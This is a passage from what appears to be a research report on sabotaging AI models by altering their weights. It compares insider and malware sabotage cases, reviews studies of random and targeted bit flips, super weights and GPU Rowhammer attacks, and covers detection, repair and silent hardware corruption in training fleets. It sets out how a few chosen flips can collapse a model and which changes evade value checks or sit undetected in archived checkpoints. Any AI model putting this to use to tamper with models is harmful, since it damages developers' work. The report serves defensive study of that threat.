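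If the allegation about the shared weights is true, it is the nearest known precedent for the kind of attack this report considers. The remedy was simple because the model was public and an intact copy could be downloaded. A developer whose own unreleased model had been altered would need its own intact copy. The alleged damage was also obvious enough that the researchers knew within days that something was wrong, though they did not know why.

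No source gives the delay in days or GPU-hours. Jobs failed intermittently for several months, but this does not mean work was delayed by several months, since some jobs ran normally and people could do other work. The main documented harm is the time engineers spent searching, and the only evidence of how long that took comes from the colleagues.

In August 2026 China's Supreme People's Procuratorate publicised a deletion case that it called Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026) reports that an employee who wanted storage space for private work deleted 89 TB of company data in 17 hours. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) gives the sentence as five years and ten months in prison, plus about 204,000 yuan in compensation. The employee was not trying to delay anyone, so the case offers little evidence about deletion as a weapon.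 However, nobody disputed how much data was missing or how long the deletion took, whereas ByteDance and its former intern still disagree about the nature of the interference and how long it lasted.

### The cases compared

| | Fast16 | Stuxnet | ByteDance intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Malware that spread inside the target's network | Malware, reportedly installed by an agent | An employee's ordinary access |
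| Undetected time | Unknown for the victims; 21 years for the public | About 3 years | 10 days by the intern's account, over 4 months by the colleagues' |
| How it came to light | A leak from the NSA, then analysis by security firms | Spread to outside computers and crashed them | The victims' own search |
| Proven effect | None | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced, probably because of Stuxnet | About five stopped jobs, by the intern's admission |
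| Documented delay | None | Disputed | None |

The operations that stayed hidden longest also took the most work. Symantec's researchers told Zero Day that the expertise and effort behind fast16 were "massive", and Maschmeyer estimates that Stuxnet took five years to develop. The ByteDance intern already had access and, for the part the intern admits, needed only a short program. This fits the earlier argument that insiders avoid much of the work of breaking in secretly. But the intern was also the only one of the three saboteurs whom the victims caught without outside help, perhaps because few people could have been responsible.

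Among the known cases, those that went undetected longer do not have larger proven effects. The operation that stayed secret longest has no known effect. The evidence is strongest where machines physically broke and outsiders could count them, which would not be possible after an attack on model weights.

There is no proof in any of the three cases that a victim relied on false results for a long time without noticing anything wrong. Centrifuges broke at Natanz, jobs failed at ByteDance, and the users targeted by fast16 may have changed software versions because their results looked odd. The attackers hid the cause of these problems better than the problems themselves, and the harm seems to have come from failed work and fruitless searches for the cause. Corrupted weights could do harm in the same way. It would be more worrying if a developer trained or deployed a damaged model for months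 believing it was sound, but these cases offer no confirmed precedent for that.

### What known cases cannot show

That possibility is also the least likely to leave a precedent, because the known cases are the operations that failed to stay secret. Fast16, for example, might still be unnoticed among millions of other files if there had been no leak from the attackers' side.

Suppose, for illustration, that saboteurs carry out 100 operations, half of them crude and half subtle, and that victims discover 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The public record would then contain 40 crude operations and 5 subtle ones. A reader would conclude that subtle sabotage is rare, even though it is as common as crude sabotage.

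The unknown cases probably include both the most damaging operations and many that achieved nothing, since a change to a file that makes no difference to anyone's work is even less likely to be noticed than one that does great harm. The known cases therefore cannot be used to estimate the proportion of each, the average delay, or the probability of success.

Figures for how long sabotage goes undetected have a similar bias, because they exclude operations that are still undiscovered and running, which may be the longest. How sabotage is discovered also affects which cases are known. Security firms found fast16 and Stuxnet because both were programs that could be copied, shared and studied. An insider who alters a file with ordinary permissions may leave no such program behind, and the employer can keep the matter quiet. ByteDance, for example, had dismissed its intern two months before rumours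 forced it to comment.

Some deletions also go unreported, since a company that quickly restores its files from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Comparing the known cases of sabotage with the known cases of deletion therefore means comparing two samples with different biases. Experiments on deliberately damaged models avoid this problem because the researchers know every change they made, including those that had no effect.

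## How much random damage a language model tolerates

Most researchers who deliberately damage language models do so at random, because they are studying faulty memory chips and stray radiation rather than sabotage. Their experiments are still a useful baseline for tampering, since an intruder who knows nothing about a model can do little better than change its weights at random. The damaged model works almost as well as before in most trials, but in a few it produces nonsense, which a single changed bit can cause.

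### Why small errors tend to cancel

A language model consists mainly of linear layers. Each output of a linear layer is a sum of up to several thousand terms, each an input multiplied by a weight. If every weight is slightly wrong in a random direction, the errors partly cancel. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight is off by 0.001. If all the errors had the same sign, the sum would be off by about 4.1. If the signs are random, the typical error is only 0.001 times the square root of 4,096, or 0.064. The useful part of the sum does not cancel, because training has adjusted the weights so that many terms reinforce one another when the relevant pattern appears in the input.

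Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in the intermediate results of three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. Where the flip occurred hardly affected accuracy, except that flips in the last three or four of about 30 blocks of layers reduced it more. They attribute this to later layers partly correcting earlier errors. They also found that layers that widen the data dilute an error by spreading it over more numbers, while layers that narrow the data concentrate it.

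All this works for many independent errors of similar size. If one error is enormous, the others cannot cancel it.

### Quantization and pruning

Developers rely on this tolerance whenever they quantize a model, or store its weights in fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 discards three quarters of the stored data. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with its 8-bit and 4-bit versions and found only a slight loss of accuracy. Rounding changes nearly every weight, but never by more than a fixed step. The method they used, GPTQ, also chooses its rounding to keep each layer's output close to the original, so quantization is gentler than random damage of the same average size.

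Pruning removes weights, usually the ones that contribute least. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes two defences against bit flips that, like pruning, rely on some weights being unnecessary. One, for image models, uses the lowest bit of every weight for an error check and sets any weight that fails the check to zero. Accuracy stays above 85% with up to 2 flips per 100,000 bits, a rate at which the check would zero a few weights in every ten thousand. The other finds weights with almost no effect and uses their places in the network to share the work of important ones, and performance drops by no more than 2%. Evidently many weights are dispensable, though a random change can also hit an important one.

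### Why some bits matter more than others

How far a flip moves a weight depends on the number format. Developers commonly use bfloat16, which works like scientific notation in base 2. It has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent *e* and seven for a fraction *f*:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *f*)

The nearest bfloat16 number to 0.01 is 1.28125 × 2^−7, so the stored exponent is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping one bit has these effects:

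| Bit flipped | 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01007, a change of 0.6% |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0139 |
| Sign bit | −0.01 |
| One of the three lowest exponent bits | 0.02, 0.04 or 0.16 |
| One of the next four exponent bits | 0.00004 or less |
| Top exponent bit | 3.4 × 10^36 |

Flipping a weight's top exponent bit almost always multiplies the weight by 2^128, because that bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, which covers nearly all weights. For a weight like 0.01, flipping any one of the other 15 bits increases its magnitude at most 16-fold, and some of these flips shrink it.

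Experiments match the arithmetic. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in one position at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Flipping sign or fraction bits made no significant difference until about 1 in 100,000 were flipped. At the top exponent bit, an average of 1.5 flips per trial reduced the model to near-random guessing in 10 of 100 trials. However, the flips affected both the weights and the activations, the intermediate results a model computes and then discards. Activations outnumbered weights by 156 to 1, so nearly all the flips landed in activations, and the 10% figure is a poor guide to damage in stored files.

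*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found a similar pattern for errors in GPU instructions on 32-bit numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit silently corrupted the output 23.4% of the time in GPT2, which was 26.5 times the rate for low-order bits, and 24.2% of the time in Llama3.2, which was 95.8 times the rate. When Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into the training of a small model in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, only faults in exponent bits had a measurable effect.

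Other formats limit the damage. Float16 also uses 16 bits but has only five for the exponent, so flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into about 655. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one bit changes it by at most 128 steps out of 256. Huang and colleagues rank quantized integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Sun and colleagues also found bfloat16 the most fragile, and their 8-bit and 4-bit models kept nearly all their accuracy after a random fault in a weight.

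### The OPT-125M scan

Even integer weights are not completely safe. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit with a probability of 3 × 10^−4, or about 1 in 3,300. They ran 500 trials, each with a different random set of flips. The damaged layers hold about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped about 200,000 bits.

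They measured the damage by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts real text. If the model gives probability *p* to the token (the word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, then over a whole text

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

The average in brackets is the loss that training minimizes. The undamaged OPT-125M has a perplexity of about 25, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Liu and Chen counted any trial with a perplexity above 100 as a catastrophic failure, because none of their undamaged models came near that figure.

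Most trials stayed close to normal. In 26 of the 500, or 5.2%, perplexity passed 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

Liu and Chen then narrowed down the flips in some of the failed trials until they found individual bits that could cause a collapse alone, which they call single points of failure. Flipping one of them raised the perplexity of OPT-125M from 25 to about 2,480. The bits they traced in that model all belonged to weights that multiply the same input, which reached a size of about 6 while the inputs around it mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The error in a layer's output equals the error in the weight times the input, so the same flip caused about 30 times as much output error there as it would have in a weight that multiplies a nearby input. They also verified single points of failure in two models with 7 billion parameters, and in both, the weight multiplied the largest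 input of its layer.

If a single flipped bit caused each collapse, the 5.2% failure rate implies roughly 180 of these bits among the 680 million. One random flip would then have about a 1 in 4 million chance of hitting one. The number of such bits is smaller if some collapses needed several flips together.

### Whether size helps

Liu and Chen repeated the scan on four larger models, with 1,000 trials each and the same flip probability:

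| Model | Average flips per trial | Failed trials | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 |

The smallest model failed most often, but size does not explain the differences among the others. The two 7-billion-parameter models received almost the same number of bit flips, yet one failed 34 times as often as the other. A rate based on one or two failures is very uncertain, but not enough to account for that gap.

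Sun and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found no clear relationship between size and resilience. They also write that larger models are becoming more vulnerable to memory faults, but their comparison does not support this.

With much heavier damage, a model's size makes little practical difference. *SANAI* (2026) reports tests of 8-bit models with at least 1% of their bits flipped. Unprotected models below 3 billion parameters reached the test's perplexity ceiling of one million, while larger ones scored between 100 and 100,000. All of them answered questions no better than chance. 8-bit models therefore go from usually unharmed to reliably ruined somewhere between 0.03% and 1% of bits flipped.

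Evidence is mixed on whether mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, tolerate damage better than conventional models. Huang and colleagues tested one with 41.9 billion parameters on science questions. A flipped weight bit lowered its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for a smaller conventional model from the same family, because damage to an idle sub-network has no effect. Sun and colleagues found their mixture-of-experts model slightly more fragile than a conventional one on multiple-choice questions, but sturdier when generating text. Spare sub-networks don't fully protect a model, because an error can change which ones it selects later.

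No model in these experiments has more than 42 billion parameters. It is a guess that the same pattern holds at a trillion.

### Noise in every weight, and longer training

Gaussian noise changes every weight a little, by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, whereas bit flips change some weights a lot and leave most alone. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used Gaussian noise in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* to test whether longer training makes models more fragile. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added noise to the finished weights. They scaled the noise to the spread the weights had before training, so that every model received a comparable disturbance.

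For the same amount of noise, perplexity rose more in models that had trained for longer. Longer training also improves the undamaged model. At first this improvement outweighs the added fragility, so models trained for longer still perform better with noise. Beyond some point, further training makes performance with noise worse, and this point comes earlier when there is more noise.

It is uncertain whether this applies to large models. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while an influential estimate put the most efficient amount at about 20 per parameter. But their evidence from larger models comes from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), not from noise. OLMo-1B did 2% to 3% worse after fine-tuning when it had first trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model trained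 on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such decline, but it may not have trained long enough, since it had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, against roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

If the effect does hold, the late checkpoints of a long run, which are the most valuable, would tolerate less noise than the early ones. Strong noise does make the loss jump, as Banerjee and Aarne expected of random noise in general, but the size of the jump depends on the noise and the model's training, and weak noise may barely change the loss.

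### Average losses and individual outcomes

Some studies report moderate losses from random flips. Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, one at a time, and found an average performance loss of 2.28%. The largest loss for any combination of model, task and type of fault was 13.09%, on school mathematics problems. Both figures are averages over many faults, and few individual faults have an effect close to the average.

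Huang and colleagues' results show that such an average can come almost entirely from one bit. On a set of yes/no questions, their smallest model answered 84.0% correctly when undamaged and 62.8% when they flipped the top exponent bit of an intermediate result in float16. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so flips of that bit alone should lower average accuracy by 21.2/16, or 1.3 points. The average loss they measured for random flips at the same stage was also 1.3 points, so the other 15 bits together had almost no net effect.

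The mathematics results of Sun and colleagues also fit this. When they flipped two random bits in one weight, about 13% of the answers came out as repeated or meaningless text. That is close to the 12.5% chance that two random bits out of 16 include the top exponent bit. Flips confined to the fraction bits never produced garbled text, but they sometimes led to fluent answers with a mistake in them. Sun and colleagues warn that the quality of generated text can fall even where accuracy scores barely move. Random flips can therefore cause a small, unnoticed loss, but they don't do so reliably.

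Adding random flips to a rival's model mainly raises the chance of a collapse and is unlikely to produce a modest decline of, say, 5%. In bfloat16, the chance that no flip hits a top exponent bit is 52% for 10 random flips and 4% for 50. Such a hit doesn't always ruin the model, but the range between too few flips to matter and enough to risk destroying it is narrow. Neither a negligible effect nor a collapse gains the attacker more than deletion would, since almost any test will reveal a collapse. The odds are very different for an attacker who can choose the bits. Liu and Chen needed only 2 to 18 chosen flips to push each of eight models past the failure threshold.

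Gaussian noise has a more gradual effect, so it could in principle degrade a model moderately. But the published measurements are for models thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, and the effect in those models depends on how long they were trained. The measurements are not enough to predict how much a given amount of noise would degrade a particular large model.

Rare collapses also make it hard to test how robust a model is. A team that tried 20 random sets of flips on OPT-125M would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failure. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 trials, a team that ran 1,000 trials would still miss the problem more than a third of the time.

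## Why a few changed bits can ruin a model

Random damage rarely hits the few weights that matter most. When researchers choose the weights, changing just one or two can make a language model with billions of them repeat a phrase or print blank lines.

A few changed bits can ruin a model because its layers compute sums, and in some of these a single term far outweighs the rest. Errors of similar size tend to cancel, but an error in the dominant term can be too large for the others to offset. In an invented example, 4,095 terms are each about 0.01 in size with random signs, and one more term multiplies an input of 200 by a weight of 2. The small terms typically add up to about 0.6, while the large one contributes 400. Setting the weight in a small term to zero therefore changes the output by about 0.01, compared with 400 for the weight in the large term.

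### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found weights of this kind in real models and called them super weights. When they set one to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so a model that guesses still scores well above zero. On the test that asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. When they instead kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight, the average fell by less than one percentage point.

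The super weight multiplies an activation that is already unusually large, which produces an enormous one. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it, so the enormous activation reaches every later layer at full size, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrank this activation by 75%, and the model began to favour common words over meaningful ones. In one example, the intact model continued "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's first choice was "the", at 9.0%. The smaller activation explains only part of the damage, because restoring it to its original size by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

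Yu and colleagues list one to six super weights for each of their models, which have 1 to 30 billion parameters. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, and perplexity rose from about 13 or less to more than 3,500 in all of them. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activations for each of 1,000 texts, so the weak points do not depend on the input.

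In five other models, removing two weights had no measurable effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal. But they chose those weights by size alone, which the Llama-7B result had already shown to be a poor guide. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) applied Yu and colleagues' criterion to one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, and found weights whose removal made the output repetitive. The earlier search had therefore missed important weights in at least that model.

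Some newer designs may still be less vulnerable to changed bits. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested four mixture-of-experts models and found true super weights only in the Qwen3 model. Wesel proposes that most such models learn to spread work evenly among their sub-networks, or experts, so no single weight becomes indispensable. Testing this would require expensive training runs. The other three models also had unusually large activations, whose source Wesel did not find.

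### From thirteen flips to one

Work on bit flips began with image classifiers. A 2019 attack cut the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-18, from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 flips, according to Karamat and colleagues. Language models are hundreds of times larger, and some researchers expected their size to protect them.

*AttentionBreaker*, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, showed otherwise. Flipping three bits in the 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered its score from 67.3% to 0% on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing would score about 25%, so 0% almost certainly means that the altered model had stopped giving valid answers.

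Later that year, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) reported in *SBFA* that a single bit flip could ruin a model. They tested seven models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU and on SST-2, which asks whether text is positive or negative. In bfloat16, one flip reduced every model's score to 0% on both tests. When they flipped only 8-bit weights, one flip pushed the score below chance in 11 of 14 model-test combinations. The exceptions were Gemma3-12B on both tests and Qwen3-4B on SST-2. These are the attack's best results from three runs, each scored on 100 examples, so they show what is possible rather than what a typical attempt achieves.

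Guo and colleagues made models collapse using only flips that kept each changed weight within the normal range for its layer. Collapse therefore doesn't require the huge values that flipping a top exponent bit produces, and a scan for abnormal values would not catch every ruinous change. The damage also carried over to other tasks. In two models, flips found using MMLU reduced accuracy to zero on SST-2 and school mathematics, and roughly halved it on easy science questions.

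The contrast with random damage is clearest in the work of Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*. They reversed the signs of individual weights in the same part of each model, some at random and some by choice, and measured accuracy on 50 mathematics problems:

| Model | Undamaged | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 70% after 27 | 0% after 2 |
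| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% after 100 | 4% after 28 |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% after 100 | 0% after 17 |

The most fragile of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, and the two flips were in different experts. An expert handles only some of the tokens, but damage to it can also affect tokens it doesn't handle. If a damaged expert processes part of the prompt, it produces a wrong result there, and the model uses the processed prompt to generate every word. In one run, Galil and colleagues saw gibberish from the first word, although the first several words did not pass through the damaged expert.

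How vulnerable a model appears depends heavily on the method used to search for its critical bits. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 94% on SST-2 after 500 sign flips. In the same model, they found more than 70 bits that could each push accuracy below chance if flipped. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, and published counts of critical bits are minimums.

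### Whether the outputs reveal the change

Studies that look for the worst possible bit leave open what less extreme flips do. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took 64 candidate bits from each of five existing search methods and flipped them one at a time in three models, using 8-bit weights. They scored each damaged model on 1,140 MMLU questions. Added up over the five methods, the results for 320 flips per model were:

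| Model | Accuracy fell by less than 10% | By 10% to 50% | By 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 235 | 83 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 315 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 197 | 3 | 120 |

The drops are relative to the undamaged score. Even among bits that a search had singled out, most did little harm, and Gemma-2-2B was barely affected. Most of the 83 flips in the middle column for Llama-2-7B made the model collapse, rather than causing the moderate damage a patient saboteur would want. They appear in that column because the model scores only 47.1% when undamaged, so falling to the level of guessing is a drop of 47%. One search method supplied 63 of the 83, and every bit it chose raised perplexity above 100, in most cases above 1,000.

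Wang and colleagues also found that the pattern of a model's answers reveals some flips but not others. With one search method, at least 14 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half the questions, usually "A", while accuracy fell by less than 10%. A developer who looked only at the score might miss these flips, but could detect them by counting how often the model gave each answer. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 flips from the same method cut accuracy by half or more without any one answer dominating, so the score was the better signal there. With another method, 60 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B were obvious from either the score or the answers, because at least 90% of the answers were something other than A, B, C or D, often a blank line.

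These patterns come from the first token of each answer. Longer responses might reveal more, since an error early in a text affects everything after it.

### Running models and stored files

Much of this research assumes an attacker who disturbs the memory of a running model. The best-known method is Rowhammer, an electrical effect in which heavy use of one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. These flips are hard to produce, so researchers try to do the most damage with the fewest. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight flips on one workstation GPU and none on a laptop GPU or an A100, a data-centre GPU.

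Bit flips are no longer as scarce. *GPUThor* (2026) reports 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPU models with error correction turned off. Error correction repairs single flips. However, the tests also produced 387 double flips that it could detect but not repair, and two triple flips that it would have missed. An attacker still cannot freely choose where the flips land, and these cards use a different type of memory from the A100.

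An intruder who can rewrite a stored checkpoint has no such limits and can change any or all of the weights, so it hardly matters how many bits it takes to ruin the model. Keeping the change small doesn't help the intruder evade file checks either, because flipping even one bit alters the file's hash. When bits flip in a running model, the stored file still matches its hash, and reloading it removes the damage. During training, however, the software would save the damaged weights in the next checkpoint and compute a new hash from them.

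The intruder also needs to know which weights matter, and may be able to find out from a closely related model. Wang and colleagues found that many positions where changes harmed a public language model were also harmful to change in image-and-text models built on it. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same places before and after a model was trained to follow instructions. An unreleased model trained from scratch may have no closely related public model, but anyone who can write to its files can probably read them too.

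The larger obstacle to lasting harm is that collapse is easy to see. Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from OLMo-1B, which raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. Training resumed from this model would start with a loss of about 10.8 instead of 2.6. Developers record the loss at every step, so they would know within minutes that something was wrong.

*SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial counterexample, in which bit flips lowered a model's performance on tasks while its text still read naturally. Someone who only chatted with the model could miss the damage, but measuring its performance would reveal it. The reverse also happens. OLMo-7B lost its ability to predict text but still scored 60.5% on easy science questions, down from 73.3%, and Wesel's damaged Qwen3 model stayed above chance on MMLU while writing nonsense. A developer who relied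 on a single multiple-choice test could underestimate such damage, but reading a few outputs would make it clear.

None of these experiments shows a model that works well enough to avoid suspicion but badly enough to set its developer back by months. They are much stronger evidence that changed bits can disrupt a model than that they can do lasting harm unnoticed. If a checkpoint is in daily use, ruining it with a few changes would achieve about as much as deleting it, plus some time spent looking for the cause. An archived checkpoint is different because nobody runs it until the developer needs it, so the damage could go unnoticed until then.

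### Protecting weights and repairing damage

If only a few weights are critical, a developer could protect them, for example by keeping spare copies. Galil and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by allowing an attacker up to ten bit flips. Protecting about 250 weights in ResNet-50, or 0.001% of the total, cut the average loss of accuracy from 94% to 39%, and protecting 1% cut it to 1.3%. Protection worked less well for MobileNet-V2, which still lost 44% with 1% of its weights protected. Language models may be harder to protect. When Guo and colleagues excluded the most vulnerable component of Llama-3.1-8B from their search, they still found 18 single flips elsewhere that each ruined the model.

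Karamat and colleagues focus on finding the damage afterwards. If a clean copy is available, their software runs both models on the same inputs and compares the intermediate results block by block. The results match until the damaged block, then diverge. The software then compares hashes of the weight arrays within that block, and finally the individual weights. It located every fault they introduced in Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and replacing the damaged array restored full accuracy.

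Without a clean copy, the software slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and measures the loss. Weakening a damaged block improves the model, and strengthening it makes the model much worse, whereas a healthy block shows little response. This identified the right block in all eight single-fault tests. Switching that block off gave a partial repair:

| Model | Undamaged MMLU score | After one flip | After switching off the block |
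|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

A model that has lost 10 to 13 points can keep a service running temporarily, but it is a poor starting point for further training. The method also works only when the damage is severe enough to make one block stand out. Karamat and colleagues tested it on flips chosen for their large effect, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would handle small changes spread over many blocks.

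A developer with a clean copy of the model can load it instead of repairing the damaged one. Karamat and colleagues object that moving whole models is slow and that saved copies may be damaged too. The first objection is weak for a large developer, since storage that delivers 10 GB a second can read a 2 TB model in under four minutes. After deliberate tampering, comparing the whole model with a clean copy is also safer than a targeted repair, because the intruder may have made other changes that the tests don't reveal.

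## Accidental silent data corruption in training fleets

Faulty hardware regularly damages large training runs by returning wrong numbers without reporting an error. Companies that operate training fleets have published how often this happens, how they detect it and how long they spend looking for the cause. Their figures are the best evidence of what developers do when training goes wrong for no visible reason, as it might after tampering.

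### Why error-correcting memory misses faulty arithmetic

A GPU does its arithmetic with billions of transistors. If a manufacturing flaw or wear leaves one of them stuck or slow, certain calculations come out wrong. The chip has nothing to compare the result with, so the program keeps running unless the wrong number crashes it.

Data-centre memory has a safeguard called error-correcting code (ECC). When the memory stores a block of data, it computes a few check bits from the block and stores them alongside. When it reads the block back, it repeats the computation and compares the results, which lets it correct a flipped bit. But ECC protects a number only once it has reached the memory. If a faulty arithmetic unit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory computes check bits for 7 and stores it without detecting an error.

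*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates to find out what such errors look like. The simulations held one signal at a time stuck at 0 or 1 while the GPU ran 63 small programs. About 25,000 simulations ended with wrong output and no alarm, and 28,000 ended in a detected error or a hang. Just over half of the 600 million wrong values were zeros, 48% were ordinary-looking numbers, and only 1% were infinities or NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result), which software checks often look for.

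These errors differ from the random single-bit flips used in many experiments on damaged models. Of the numbers with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had just one wrong bit, and the exponent bits, where a flip does the most harm, changed least often. But a fault in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of a whole processor block.

### How often it happens

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's fleet can silently produce wrong results. The figure ranges from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. Meta likewise reports about one fault per thousand devices. A defective chip usually computes correctly. When Google added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators it knew to be defective, the median rate was 916,000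 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 45 days. At these rates, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 defective ones and produce a wrong output roughly every three days.

Counts from real training runs are of the same order of magnitude. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption in a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. These made up 5.5% of all interruptions and were all traceable to seven servers. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance.

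| Fleet | Events | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 6 interruptions | 21 million | 3.5 million |
| Meta, later job | 37 interruptions, from 7 servers | about 57 million | 1.5 million |
| ByteDance | 18 incidents, from 13 GPUs | 35 million | 1.9 million |

The GPU-hours for the later Meta job are estimated from its overall interruption rate, assuming eight GPUs per server. At the ByteDance rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days.

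The rows count slightly different things. Meta counted only incidents that interrupted a job, whereas Lei and colleagues ran a detector throughout training, and only 3 of their 18 incidents showed up as failures. If the same proportion held for Llama 3, about 30 silent incidents would have accompanied the six that Meta counted, though the two companies' hardware and checks may differ too much for this estimate to be reliable.

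Google's best-known figure, from *Gemini* (2023), is a prediction that silent corruption would affect training "every week or two" on a large fleet of unstated size. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports measured rates. The software repeated about 0.25% of training steps because their metrics looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats turned out to involve hardware corruption. That is about one step in 6,700, counting only errors that raised suspicion.

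Most of the 6,096 "implicit errors" that ByteDance recorded in three months were probably not silent corruption, so this much larger figure should not be cited beside these rates, although it sometimes is. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies 5,506 of them as jobs that hung, 442 as jobs that slowed down, and 148 as errors involving NaN values.

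### ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such faults. It examines 23 GPUs with confirmed faults from ByteDance's production clusters. Ten failed a numerical check in offline tests that ran real training workloads. The other 13 were discovered during live training. The first signs were crashes, NaN in the loss, invalid values, data of the wrong shape, or a model that learned less well than expected.

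Some of these signs were misleading. In one case, a GPU made an error while sorting tokens among the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The program crashed a few operations later, at a line of code that was correct, so the error message made the fault look like a software bug.

In another case, the loss suddenly jumped. Engineers ran the same stretch of training ten times on the same cluster, from the same checkpoint. The first two runs spiked and the next two were normal. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, but at different steps from before. A software bug would usually cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers concluded that the hardware was at fault and took the affected machines offline.

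Zheng and colleagues also found that tests before deployment caught 25% of the faults, while another 25% surfaced within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time. They attribute the late faults to wear, citing the manufacturer's analysis. Wear would explain why the errors increased, but the dates alone are weaker evidence of it, because a flaw present from the start may go unnoticed until a workload triggers it. Mitra and colleagues emphasize flaws that factory tests miss more than wear, although 29% of the chips that Google sent back for analysis had failed early in use. Either way, a developer cannot rely on testing its hardware once. On one Google platform, a few days of tests before deployment found only 12% of the machines that proved defective.

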